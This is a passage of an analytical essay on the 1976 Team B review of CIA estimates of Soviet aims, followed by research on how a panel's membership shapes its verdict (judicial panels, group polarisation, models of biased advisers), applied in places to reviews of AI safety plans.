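Both accounts may be largely true. Pipes had first-hand knowledge only of his own panel, and only from late July, whereas the committee was describing all three panels. Board members could have suggested names for the CIA's list, or suggested leaders, without his knowing. But neither the committee nor Rovner identifies anyone the board suggested for Team B, so it is unclear how much the board influenced this panel.

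The CIA shares the responsibility. It could veto Pipes's nominees and did so twice, once without explanation, but it accepted Graham, one of its best-known critics. By then the CIA, the board and Pipes all understood that the panel was supposed to challenge the estimate from one side, so it mattered less who proposed each name.

### The mandate

The panel's instructions also favored a hawkish conclusion. According to Team B, its mandate was to examine the data independently and decide "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the analysts who wrote the estimates believed. If so, the panel was also to explain why the estimates were unsatisfactory.

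Nobody asked the panel whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were less threatening than the official view held. That was plausible, since the State Department's intelligence analysts dissented in that direction the same year. The mandate also required only a good case for the greater threat, and ambiguous evidence can support good cases for several incompatible conclusions. Suppose the data made it 60 percent likely that the official view was right and 40 percent likely that Soviet aims were more threatening. A competent panel could honestly report a good case for the greater threat, even though the official view was more likely to be right. Under the mandate, the panel would then have explained what was wrong with the official view.

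The Senate committee described the task more neutrally than Team B did, as finding out whether the data would support conclusions "different" from the official ones. Team B wrote its description at the end of the exercise, so it may reflect how the panel had come to see its job. The committee believed that PFIAB and Bush had agreed only to an alternative to certain parts of the 1976 estimate, and it criticised Team B for spending so much effort on much older estimates.

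Pipes replied that the panel could not have exceeded its mandate because nobody responsible had ever limited it. When he asked CIA officials how far his inquiry could go, he got a vague answer and concluded that he could decide for himself. Soon after work began, the CIA asked the panel not to engage in "recriminations" about its past record. The panel refused, reasoning that an alternative estimate would be of little use if the analysts went back to their old methods as soon as the panel dissolved. Galvin, a member of the board that had proposed the inquiry, told Pipes he agreed.

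### Advocate or judge?

Before he accepted, Pipes asked whether the panel should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. The officials he consulted included the CIA's deputy director and Howard Stoertz, the head of Team A. They told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should "make as strong a case as you can".

That is the job of an advocate, who looks for the best arguments on one side and has no duty to say how likely that side is to be right. Advocacy can be very useful when a capable opponent argues the other side and somebody neutral decides, but the 1976 exercise had neither.

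Team A's job was to produce a best estimate, not to argue the opposite view, and its members disagreed among themselves. They included Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, who was at least as worried about the Soviet Union as anyone on Team B. He also briefed Team B. The Senate committee complained that the exercise had wrongly cast the agencies as "doves". Because Team B came from one end of the range of opinion and Team A was spread across it, any compromise between them would fall on the more alarmed side of the middle.

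The exercise also had no neutral judge. PFIAB heard both sides on 2 December, but it had proposed the challenge because it already thought the estimates too complacent. Pipes was later told that many board members considered what they heard that day the first realistic assessment of Soviet intentions they had been given. Bush would decide what went into the official estimate, but he depended on Team A, one of the two sides, to write it.

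Readers of Team B's report could easily mistake its one-sided case for an impartial finding. In the introduction, the panel called its work a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation", and it went on to say that "all the evidence" pointed to an unwavering Soviet commitment to world hegemony. The panel was thus claiming to have weighed even the awkward evidence that an advocate may leave out.

Ten years later Pipes was still mixing the roles of advocate and investigator. He compared the panel to a doctor who diagnoses a terminal illness, and defended its interest in past estimates by pointing to the commission on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Doctors and accident investigators are supposed to reach the most likely explanation. If a doctor had been told to make the strongest case for cancer, the patient would need to know that before acting on the diagnosis.

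Stoertz made a related complaint in his reply to Pipes's article, that the exercise had focused so heavily on differences that it obscured large areas of agreement about the Soviet threat. He wrote that the agencies were by then using outside consultants more widely, but as advisers instead of competitors, and were choosing them from a broader range of viewpoints.

### The Senate committee's case

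The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in February 1978. It had studied the estimates back to 1959 and interviewed people from both sides and from PFIAB. It made no attempt to say who was right about the Soviet Union, and confined itself to the procedure. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Outside experts may legitimately review the official estimates, and the estimates would benefit from it.
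2. The evidence is often conflicting and ambiguous, so the reviewers need a balance of views to evaluate it properly.
3. The members of Team B came from "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion".
4. The outcome was therefore predetermined, and the exercise contributed less than it could have.

The committee objected to any one-sided panel, "whether 'hard' or 'soft'". It wanted future panels to be broadly representative, and it wanted the officials who commissioned them to supervise them more strictly. It also thought the official estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful.

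Pipes attacked the inquiry by pointing to the backgrounds of the people who ran it. Harold Ford, who drafted the report, had recently retired from the CIA and later returned to it, and the committee's staff director had worked against missile defence as a Senate aide. Ford's connection to the CIA was fair to raise, because he was judging a case that mattered to his former colleagues. But raising it is hard to reconcile with Pipes's view that a person's motives have no bearing on whether a statement is true. By that standard, readers should have judged the committee, like Team B, only on its arguments.

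The inquiry also seems to have been less one-sided than Pipes suggested. By his own account, an early draft accused the panel of conspiring with PFIAB and of reaching its conclusions before it saw the evidence. Pipes, Nitze and Graham read the draft and sent rebuttals, and the published version contains neither charge. The criticism of the panel's membership remained, even though these three members had been able to answer it. Two days before the committee approved the report, a CIA official called it "a dead horse" in an internal memo, *SSCI Statement on A/B Team* (1978), and complained that it criticized both teams.

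The third step of the committee's argument is secure, because Team B had said the same about itself. The dispute is mainly over the fourth step. Senator Wallop thought that "predetermined" implied academic dishonesty, but honest experts can still give an answer that everyone could have predicted.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a panel would report a greater Soviet threat 95 percent of the time if the threat were real and 90 percent of the time if it were not. A reader who thought the threat 50 percent likely before hearing the panel's verdict should think it only about 51 percent likely afterward. If another panel would report the threat 80 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not, the same verdict should take the reader from 50 percent to about 73 percent. The first panel may well be right, but its verdict should barely change the reader's estimate.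 Its evidence and arguments can still be worth reading, and the committee found "some valid criticisms" in Team B's work.

### Hart, Moynihan and Wallop

Gary Hart, one of three senators who added separate views to the report, thought the committee had been too mild. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. As evidence, he cited PFIAB's preoccupation with the estimates' conclusions in its letters, and a panel of experts whose views were known and who were told to advocate a position.

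Hart was right about the letters and the instructions, but they do not prove a political motive, because people who sincerely believed that the government was misjudging a mortal danger would have written similar letters. He claimed that the exercise had "intimidated and stifled" more balanced opinions. That may have been true of some analysts, but the State Department still dissented forcefully in the 1976 estimate, arguing that Soviet leaders did not regard the ability to win a nuclear war as a practical objective.

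Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended how the panel was chosen. He wrote that its purpose was to find out why earlier estimates of Soviet forces had been so misleading, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with those estimates. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the missile gap. He also warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

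His comparison with the missile gap holds for only part of the question. By 1962 satellite photographs had shown that there was no gap, so his imaginary panel would have been investigating a known error. In 1976 it was equally well known that the estimates of the 1960s had undercounted Soviet missiles, and even the CIA's in-house reviewers acknowledged it. Rovner reports that they thought the agencies had a good record of detecting new weapons, but found that the estimates of the mid- and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviets were to build a large force. People still disagreed, however, about whether the agencies had also misjudged Soviet aims, and a panel chosen for believing that they had could not settle that disagreement.

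Moynihan's warning about accusations of bias is sensible, but in this case the panel's own introduction supports the accusation. He proposed judging institutions and arguments by how well they had "predicted and explained recent events". In 1978 he thought that the official estimates had failed this test and that Team B offered a better chance of success, but Team B's forecasts of particular weapons turned out badly.

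Malcolm Wallop argued that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, so the committee could not judge the quality of the two sides' work while refusing to say who was right. He suspected that the committee had let opinions about the Soviet Union influence its judgment while claiming to discuss only procedure.

Wallop was right that the committee could show the panel was one-sided, but not that this had made the report less accurate. Showing that would have required checking the report against the facts, and in 1978 nobody in Washington had access to the facts about Soviet intentions. Officials who commission a panel have to appoint its members long before they can know who was right, and until then they can judge only the procedure. Wallop proposed using several competing teams of analysts, "each making the best possible case", but in 1976 there was only one outside team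 on Soviet objectives.

Senators Moynihan and Wallop both wanted accuracy to settle the matter, but they had no agreed way to measure it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle in which politicians blame the agencies first for missing a threat and then for exaggerating one. They argue that the opposing camps need to agree on measures of accuracy transparent enough to convince both that the estimates are not political. The two sides could have agreed on such measures for the number of Soviet bombers, but this would have been much harder for Soviet aims, because they could not agree on what would count as evidence.

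### Did politics choose the panel?

Rovner makes a more careful version of Hart's charge by distinguishing direct politicisation, in which leaders press analysts to change particular conclusions, from indirect politicisation, in which leaders tacitly signal what sort of conclusion they would welcome. In 1969, Nixon's Defense Secretary objected to a paragraph in a draft estimate, and the CIA's director removed it. Rovner considers that case direct politicisation, but he considers Team B indirect.

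Rovner's explanation starts with the Republican primaries. In 1975 Ford supported détente and the estimates broadly supported it too, so he could put off PFIAB's proposal. By the spring of 1976, Reagan's attacks had changed the situation. Ford stopped using the word "détente" and shelved the SALT talks for the rest of the year. On 23 March he lost the North Carolina primary, and by mid-May Reagan led him by 468 committed delegates to 318. Bush approved the exercise later that month. Rovner argues that by letting well-known hawks challenge the estimate, the White House created an expectation that the next one would be more hawkish, and then had no need to interfere further.

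In April, Bush's deputy, George Carver, had warned him that hardliners on the board wanted intelligence officers to influence policy by "calling attention to the worst things the Soviets could do". Colby had raised similar concerns the year before, even though he took the Soviet threat seriously. After leaving the CIA, he joined the Committee on the Present Danger, which Nitze had helped to found.

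Rovner's account relies on timing, which is only circumstantial evidence, and he acknowledges that nobody knows for certain why Bush agreed. Hyland thought the exercise would take pressure off the CIA by letting it confront its critics, and later called it "a case of self-inflicted damage" because the panel attacked the policy of Ford's own administration. Rovner still gives a plausible reason why the White House did not insist on a more balanced panel, but he does not show that it wanted these particular members, let alone their errors.

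Paul Warnke, who led the SALT II negotiations under Carter, criticised the panel in a 1999 review of Cahn's book. He thought it should have been obvious that an "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives would produce nothing useful. He also complained that every member had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm". Warnke was hardly neutral, since Nitze and Pipes had campaigned against the treaty he was negotiating. His description also does not fit every member. Pipes had spent most of his career on Russian history, and Wolfowitz was early in his. The two complaints also conflict somewhat, because if no panel could have said anything useful about Soviet aims, a more balanced one would have failed too.

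### The technical panels

The other two B Teams are the closest thing to a comparison. They worked at the same time and under the same overall rules, and their members also came from outside the CIA. Pipes says they were easier to staff because their subjects were narrowly technical. The Senate committee considered these teams' discussions with the government's analysts the most rewarding part of the exercise and praised the "mutual give-and-take". Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official who dismissed Team B as "a team of howling right-wingers", thought some of the technical debate was useful, particularly on air defence.

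But Soviet records later showed that the official estimate of missile accuracy was more wrong after the panel's review than before it. The Senate committee could not have known this in 1978. It could see only that the two sides had listened to each other, which did not guarantee that they had agreed on the right number.

Team B, by contrast, had bad-tempered and unproductive dealings with the analysts, yet on one question, the Soviet wish for superiority, it was closer to the truth than they were. Good procedure and accurate results do not always go together, though two cases are little evidence of how often they do.

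We can't tell from the accuracy panel whether one-sided membership caused the errors. That panel may have been balanced and erred anyway, since the committee criticised only the composition of Team B. But the published report doesn't describe what the technical experts believed beforehand, and PFIAB had helped to choose them too. The board had also picked missile accuracy and air defence because it suspected that the agencies were underestimating the Soviets in both, and experts who look for an underestimate are more likely to report one, whatever their own opinions.

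The three panels also differed in several ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference produced the better discussions. Team B faced a political question and a hostile audience, and its members had a known leaning. The engineers discussing missile tests had common methods and could settle at least some points by calculation.

### Which causes fit the errors?

At least five things could have caused Team B's errors. They would have acted at different stages and produced different kinds of mistake, so the record contains more evidence about some than others.

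The Senate committee described the supervision of Team B as "fairly loose", although the CIA was watching. Its liaison officer, John Paisley, attended most of the meetings and, Pipes believed, sent alarmed reports back to headquarters. But when the CIA objected to the panel's interest in old estimates, the panel carried on and faced no consequences. Stricter supervision would probably have kept Team B closer to the 1976 estimate. It might also have led somebody to ask for probabilities or for evidence against the panel's conclusions, but there is no sign that Paisley or his superiors wanted to check its forecasts. Paisley was also not ideal for that job, because he had helped to draft earlier estimates.

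**Mismatched seniority.** Pipes conceded that the junior analysts who argued for Team A on 5 November would have felt intimidated "even if they had had a better case to make". This mismatch may have helped the errors in Team B's first draft go uncorrected, but it cannot have caused them, because the panel had finished and exchanged the draft in late October. The meeting was the main chance to challenge the draft in person, and the panel then had almost four weeks to revise it. Pipes describes large changes to Team A's draft during that period but none to his own panel's conclusions. More experienced opponents might have forced some changes, though a panel that had already settled its own arguments and agreed on a text might not have listened to them either.

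Intelligence could not show directly what Soviet leaders wanted. Garthoff writes that information could never have resolved the debate over whether they believed superiority was attainable, and that even now it cannot be fully resolved. This explains why the argument went on for so long and why the members' general beliefs about the Soviet Union mattered so much, but it does not explain the mistakes about weapons. How many Backfire bombers the Soviets would have was uncertain, but the question had a definite answer, and Team B got it badly wrong. The panel's view of Soviet aims may still have affected its weapons estimates, because once it had decided that the Soviets wanted to win a nuclear war, it had a reason to expect a large intercontinental bomber force.

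Team B's slanted instructions explain its omissions well but its false statements less well. They gave the panel no reason to look for places where the agencies had overestimated the Soviets, though there were some, and they encouraged it to present possibilities as threats. But a panel can argue for a greater Soviet threat without predicting 500 bombers, and the officials told Pipes to make a strong case only if he disagreed with the estimate. A panel of moderate experts with the same mandate might have written a more cautious brief, or reported that there was no good case to make. Garthoff remarks that 1976 needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'", but there was no such panel to compare with Team B.

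The members' shared outlook best fits the pattern of errors. Nearly all the mistakes exaggerated the threat, and several occurred where the panel lacked evidence and had to rely on what it already believed. The clearest example is the passage on the missing submarine-detection system. A member who doubted that the Soviets had such a system would have had good reason to object, but no member's known opinions made that objection likely. The official analysts, who had the same data and a wider range of views, were more accurate about the Backfire bomber.

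That comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the members' opinions, because the analysts also had a different mandate. The analysts held a wider range of views, yet their estimates also exaggerated the pace of Soviet modernisation throughout this period, which suggests that any panel would have made some of the same overestimates. No record exists of what each member of Team B believed about each weapon in August 1976, before the first meeting, so nobody can measure how far the evidence or the discussions changed their views.

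The officials who set up the exercise combined the last two causes. They wanted a case for a greater threat, and they accepted members who already believed in one. To separate the effects, they would have needed a second panel with either the same members and a neutral question or the same question and different members. Anderson's original suggestion that the agencies argue both sides themselves would have been cheaper, and it would have shown how strong a case the same evidence could support for the opposite view.

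## How does a panel's membership change its verdict?

People with the same leaning tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them to a panel won't correct those mistakes. Discussion can make this worse, because like-minded people sometimes hold stronger opinions after talking to each other. Adding people who disagree usually makes the verdict more moderate but not always more accurate, since the truth may be closer to one camp's view than to the middle, or outside the range of both.

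### The error of an average

Suppose that n reviewers each estimate the same quantity, such as how many bombers a country will build or how likely a safeguard is to fail, and the panel reports their average. A common way to measure how far off the average will be is its expected squared error. This is the gap between the estimate and the truth, multiplied by itself and averaged over all the ways the review might have turned out. Squaring the gap counts misses in both directions and gives large misses extra weight. For the panel's average it comes to:

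b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Here b is the bias that all the reviewers share, so b is 1 if they all tend to put the danger one unit too high. Each reviewer adds an individual error to this bias, and that error is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. Its variance is s², so s is roughly the size of a typical individual error. The correlation between reviewers' individual errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same size and in the same direction.

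Bias and correlated error are easy to confuse because both make reviewers wrong together. A bias would shift their judgments in the same direction if the review were run again, while a correlated error could shift them in either direction. For example, if all the reviewers rely on one faulty test result, they will err together, but the result could just as easily have been wrong in the other direction.

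The formula follows from adding up the errors. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Because the panel averages its estimates, we divide by n² and get s²(r + (1 − r)/n). The bias is the same in every estimate, so averaging leaves b² unchanged.

| Reviewers | Correlation (r) | Shared bias (b) | Expected squared error, with s = 1 |
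|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 1 | 1.60 |

Ten unbiased reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 have an expected squared error of 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 0.64. Since k independent reviewers would have an error of 1/k, these ten are only as accurate as about 1.6 independent ones. Ten more would reduce the error only to 0.62. A correlation that high is quite possible among experts who trained in the same places, read the same papers and received the same briefing.

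A shared bias of 1 raises the ten-member panel's error to 1.64, and adding members with the same bias can't bring it below 1.6. One unbiased reviewer would have a lower error than the whole panel. A large one-sided panel may still look more authoritative, because outsiders can count its members but can't see b or r.

If the reviewers have different biases, b is the average of those biases. If half the panel is biased upwards by 1 and half downwards by 1, the average bias is 0 and the panel's error returns to 0.64. This is the arithmetical case for mixing opinions, but it holds only if the two sides err in opposite directions.

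### When balance makes the answer worse

Two camps of experts can disagree and still both estimate too low. Suppose one camp's estimates centre on 0, the other's centre on 2, and the truth is 3. Ignoring individual errors, an evenly split panel averages 1 and misses by 2, while a panel stacked with the higher camp averages 2 and misses by 1. The split panel is closer to the truth than both camps only if the truth is between 0.5 and 1.5.

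In the 1964 estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, even the Air Force predicted far fewer than the Soviets went on to build, so no way of balancing the agencies' views would have produced the right number.

The argument for balance is that whoever appoints the panel doesn't know beforehand which camp is right. Suppose one camp answers 0, the other answers 2, and one of them is right. An evenly split panel averages 1, so it is always off by 1 and its squared error is 1. A stacked panel is either right or off by 2, so its squared error is 0 or 4. If each camp is equally likely to be right, the stacked panel's squared error averages 2, twice the split panel's. Stacking does better only if the appointer is more than 75 percent sure which camp is right, and someone that sure has little need for a panel.

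Balance also depends on which camps the organisers recognise. If they give a third camp, centred on 10, as many seats as each of the other two, the average moves from 1 to 4, whether or not the new members have any evidence. The verdict also depends on whether the panel votes or averages its members' views. If a panel of nine votes between 0 and 2, replacing one member can change the verdict from 0 to 2. The same replacement would shift an average by about 0.2.

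### When like-minded people talk

Reviewers' opinions, treated as fixed so far, can change when the panel discusses them, and this can change b, s and r all at once. Members may correct one another's mistakes, which lowers s. They may also persuade one another of the same mistake, which raises r. At a correlation of 1, the whole panel is no more accurate than one member.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested how discussion changes the views of people who already agree. They put 63 Colorado citizens into groups, some from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After discussing global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, the liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarisation, the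 tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already favoured.

A more extreme opinion can be more accurate, and most of what these groups discussed was a matter of values, with no correct answer. But if a question does have a factual answer, as parts of the global warming debate do, and two groups that start apart move further apart, at least one of them must have moved away from that answer.

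Sixty-three people from two cities are a small sample for a general law. *Deliberative Distortions*, a critique of such claims, points out that a single group discussing a single issue may or may not polarise, so the evidence has to come from many groups and many issues. It used 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss policy in small groups with a moderator and balanced briefing papers. It found no routine or strong polarisation and, if anything, a slight movement towards the middle.

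The two results are compatible because the Colorado groups were like-minded by design, whereas a Deliberative Poll brings together people with different views and gives them arguments from several sides. Together, the results suggest that polarisation depends on who is in the group and what material they are given. Team B was much more like the Colorado groups, though we can't tell whether its discussions made its members more extreme.

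### Judges on mixed and one-party panels

The best evidence on small groups of experts comes from the US federal courts of appeals, where three judges usually hear each case. The courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, so panels with different mixes of judges hear similar cases. Researchers generally classify judges by the party of the president who appointed them. This is a crude measure of opinion but is available for every judge.

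In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) studied 4,958 published decisions, containing 14,874 votes, in contested areas such as abortion, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. Panels of three Republican appointees reached the liberal result 34 percent of the time, panels of three Democratic appointees did so 61 percent of the time, and mixed panels fell in between.

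The party of a judge's colleagues mattered about as much as the judge's own. In the areas where the parties differed, Democratic appointees voted liberally 63 percent of the time when sitting with two other Democratic appointees but only 45 percent when sitting with two Republican appointees. Republican appointees voted liberally 30 percent of the time when sitting with two other Republican appointees and 44 percent when sitting with two Democratic appointees, nearly the same rate as Democratic appointees in the minority.

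Majority voting explains some of the difference between one-party panels, and Sunstein and colleagues calculated how much. In the kinds of case where panels differed, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 50 percent. If judges voted independently at those rates, at least two of three Republican appointees would vote liberally in about 27 percent of cases, and at least two of three Democratic appointees in 50 percent. The actual gap was 35 points rather than 23, so something besides majority voting pushed one-party panels further apart. The size of this extra effect is uncertain because appeal judges always vote alongside colleagues, and nobody can observe how they would vote alone.

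Sunstein and colleagues suggested several explanations. Judges in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and become more confident when others agree. A lone judge from the other party may go along with the majority to avoid the trouble of dissenting. That judge may also restrain the majority, which might not want a colleague to point out publicly that it had ignored the law. The voting records can't show whether a judge who joined the majority was persuaded or just went along.

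These effects did not appear in every kind of case. Judges of the two parties voted much alike in criminal appeals, disputes over government interference with private property, and challenges to the reach of federal power. On abortion and the death penalty, they voted differently, but their colleagues had little influence on their votes, probably because their convictions were so strong. A mixed panel on AI risk may likewise fail to moderate its members, and researchers have run experiments that bring together AI forecasters with opposed views.

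*The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen 2024) revises some of the earlier findings. It covers about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020, far more than the previous studies, and includes the routine cases they left out. In about 550,000 of the cases, one side looked weaker, as when a prisoner sued the prison authorities or an individual sued a company. The weaker side won more often when the panel had more Democratic appointees.

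| Panel | Liberal rulings (Sunstein and colleagues) | Rulings for the weaker side (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 15% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 16% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% | 17% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 20% |

The five-point difference is an increase of a third over the lower figure, and Cohen put the increase at 53 percent after adjusting for factors such as the court, the year and the type of appeal. The pattern held in all twelve courts she studied, in both politically charged and ordinary cases.

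Cohen also found the effect in roughly 200,000 criminal appeals, where all-Republican panels favoured the defendant 11 percent of the time and all-Democratic panels 16 percent. Sunstein and colleagues had found no significant effect in 1,176 criminal appeals from three courts, where the figures were 31 and 34 percent. Their sample was probably too small to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

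About 97 percent of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous, but even among these, all-Republican and all-Democratic panels reached systematically different results. Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, both former chief judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, had long argued that politics seldom decides these cases. They took the high rate of unanimous decisions as a sign that the law led judges of both parties to the same answer. But three judges may agree about a case that three others would unanimously have decided the other way. Likewise, when a panel issues a single agreed text, as Team B did, a different panel might have agreed on a different one.

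Edwards and Wald also objected that such studies leave out the most important influences on a decision, such as the facts of the case and the relevant precedents. Leaving these out would be a serious problem if some panels received stronger cases than others. But the courts assign cases almost at random, so the strength of a case should not depend on which panel hears it. Cohen's answer to this objection is therefore convincing.

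In Cohen's data, adding one Republican appointee to a Democratic panel moved the result by three points, while adding one Democratic appointee to a Republican panel moved it by one. The older figures show the same imbalance, with shifts of eleven and five points. Cohen does not know the reason, but giving the minority one seat may moderate some panels much less than others.

Specialists seem to influence a panel's verdict beyond casting their own vote. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, replicated earlier findings that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more consistently with their ideology in that area. They also found that judges who sit with a specialist are especially likely to vote in line with the specialist's views. A panel with equal numbers from each camp could therefore still favour the camp that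 supplied the acknowledged expert.

The panel's opinion of the person under review can also affect its verdict. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) used more than 400,000 appeals to compare the party of the appeal judges with that of the trial judge under review. In published cases after 2000, all-Democratic panels were about 13 percentage points more likely than all-Republican ones to reverse a trial judge appointed by a Republican president. The gap was less than half as large when the trial judge was a Democratic appointee. The effect was about the same in cases with no obvious political content, and Cohen and Dehejia concluded that it came at least partly from political affinity, not only from different legal philosophies. Reviewers of a safety plan might similarly be kinder to a developer whose outlook they share.

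The law professors Emerson Tiller and Frank Cross propose that courts use more mixed panels, or even require them. If every panel were mixed, the largest gap would fall from 27 points to 11 in the older data and from 5 points to 1 in Cohen's. Litigants' chances would depend much less on which judges they happened to get. But the decisions would not necessarily be better. These studies have no independent measure of which rulings were correct, and Cohen takes no position on which party's judges are closer to being right.

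### Advisers with opposite aims

Judges and reviewers may be biased without knowing it. Economists have also studied advisers who know the truth but distort it to get the decision they want. This second kind of bias is closer to a conflict of interest than to an honest leaning.

In a hypothetical case, an official must set the strictness of a safety rule on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level depends on how dangerous a system is, and every level is equally likely beforehand. An expert knows the right level but wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter. The official can't check what the expert says, and both consider a miss in either direction equally bad.

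If the official simply followed the expert's recommendation, the expert would add 0.1 to it. The official could see this coming and subtract 0.1, but then the expert would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. The expert can still be believed about something vaguer, namely whether the right level is above or below 0.3:

1. If the expert says "below", the official picks the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3, which is 0.15. If the expert says "above", the official picks 0.65.
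2. When the right level is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4. That is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the expert has no preference between the two answers.
3. When the right level is lower than 0.3, the expert does better by truthfully saying "below", and when it is higher, by truthfully saying "above".

The official learns something, but much less than the expert knows. If the expert wanted the rule to be stricter by 0.25 or more, even this crude message would not be credible.

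Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, modeled an official who hears in turn from two perfectly informed experts, both of whom care about the decision. Hearing both always helps if their biases run in opposite directions, but if they run in the same direction, the official gains nothing over hearing only the less biased expert. An expert who wants a stricter rule has little reason to expose exaggeration by someone else who wants the same, while one who wants a looser rule has a strong reason to.

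Even opposed experts will not reveal everything when each speaks only once. Krishna and Morgan found that a longer debate, with a chance for rebuttal, can bring out the whole truth. This is a reason to let reviewers from opposite camps answer each other in writing, instead of only filing two reports.

A real review is unlikely to satisfy all the model's conditions. The experts in the model know the right answer, but nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Two experts without good evidence will not produce any by disagreeing, and their opposed aims will not correct a mistake they share. The official in the model also knows the direction and size of each expert's bias. An official who lacks this knowledge may trust a partisan too much or an honest expert too little.

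*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) relaxes some of these conditions. In it, a partly informed leader can consult one or two advisers, and must weigh how closely each adviser's views match the leader's own against competence and a different perspective. The person who disagrees most with the leader is not necessarily the most useful one to appoint.

### Paying advocates to search

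The experts in Krishna and Morgan's model already have the information, but reviewers usually have to work to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, showed why paying two people to argue opposite sides can produce more evidence than paying one neutral investigator to examine both.

The difficulty arises when pay depends on the decision. Suppose there may be evidence that a system is more dangerous than people assume, and separate evidence that it is safer. Looking for either kind takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds half the time (these numbers are invented). If only one kind turns up, the official changes the policy to match that evidence. If both or neither turn up, the policy stays as it is.

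Suppose a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the policy changes. Looking for one kind of evidence gives a 50 percent chance of the bonus. Looking for both kinds also gives 50 percent, because the investigator finds exactly one kind half the time. The second search takes effort but brings no extra pay, since its result is as likely to cancel the first finding as to produce a change. A larger bonus would not make the second search worthwhile. Neither would a bonus for leaving the policy alone, because the investigator could collect it by doing nothing.

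Now suppose the official hires two advocates and pays each only when the policy moves in that advocate's direction. An advocate who searches wins if that search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. An advocate who does not search never wins. With a fee of 4 for winning, an advocate who searches earns 1 on average, just enough to cover the effort. Both advocates therefore search, and the official gets both kinds of evidence.

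The advantage depends heavily on how people are paid. If the official could reward the investigator for each piece of sound evidence, one neutral person would have good reason to seek both kinds. But partisans may still be cheaper. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that pay for information as well as for the decision, and finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates. People who care about the outcome will do some of the work without extra pay.

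Many expert reviewers are not paid according to their verdict. They are more likely to be rewarded through their reputation, and a reviewer who wants to be known as thorough may investigate both sides without any special incentive. The theory is most useful when reviewers would otherwise stop looking too early, as they might with a long technical plan and a short deadline.

It also assumes that the two sides can search about equally well. In a review of an AI safety plan, the developer has the models, the test results and the staff who ran the tests. A critic with little access may find nothing even if there is a serious problem, so the official should learn very little from the critic's silence.

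Advocates also have reason to hide whatever would help the other side. Hiding it does limited harm if the opponent can find it independently, but much more if only one side has access to it. In 1976 only one side had an advocate, so nobody had the job of finding what Team B left out.

Finally, somebody has to be able to tell good evidence from bad. Shapiro (2014), in *Special Interests and the Media*, modelled a journalist reporting to voters on a question where rival interest groups can make false claims that sound credible. To avoid a reputation for taking sides, the journalist passes on both groups' claims. Voters can then remain uninformed even if the journalist knows the answer. Shapiro thought this might help explain public ignorance about climate change. A panel chair anxious to appear impartial could make the same mistake by presenting a well-supported argument and a weak one as two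 respectable opinions.

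## What rules exist for choosing balanced panels, and how have they worked?

US law requires most committees that advise the federal government to be "fairly balanced", but it doesn't define balance, and courts disagree about how far they can enforce the rule. The rule has worked best where an agency had already written down what kinds of members it needed. Other methods prevent one person from choosing the panel by letting opposing sides nominate or reject candidates, or by drawing lots, but they still depend on who makes the list of candidates.

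### Three meanings of balance

People who ask for a balanced panel may want equal numbers from each camp, numbers in proportion to expert opinion, or only members without strong prior commitments. Suppose a panel has nine seats, and 70 percent of qualified experts hold a middle view of some danger, 20 percent think it is much greater, and 10 percent think it is much smaller.

| Meaning of balance | Danger much greater | Middle view | Danger much smaller | No strong commitment |
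|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| In proportion to expert opinion | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No strong prior commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Equal numbers from each camp work well when the panel's main job is to bring out the arguments, because every camp has enough members to share the work and answer the others. But somebody has to decide which camps count, and in this example a tenth of the experts get a third of the seats.

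A proportional panel gives a better picture of what the field thinks. But its makeup depends on who counts as an expert, and it will repeat any mistake that most of the field shares, such as the low missile forecasts of 1964.

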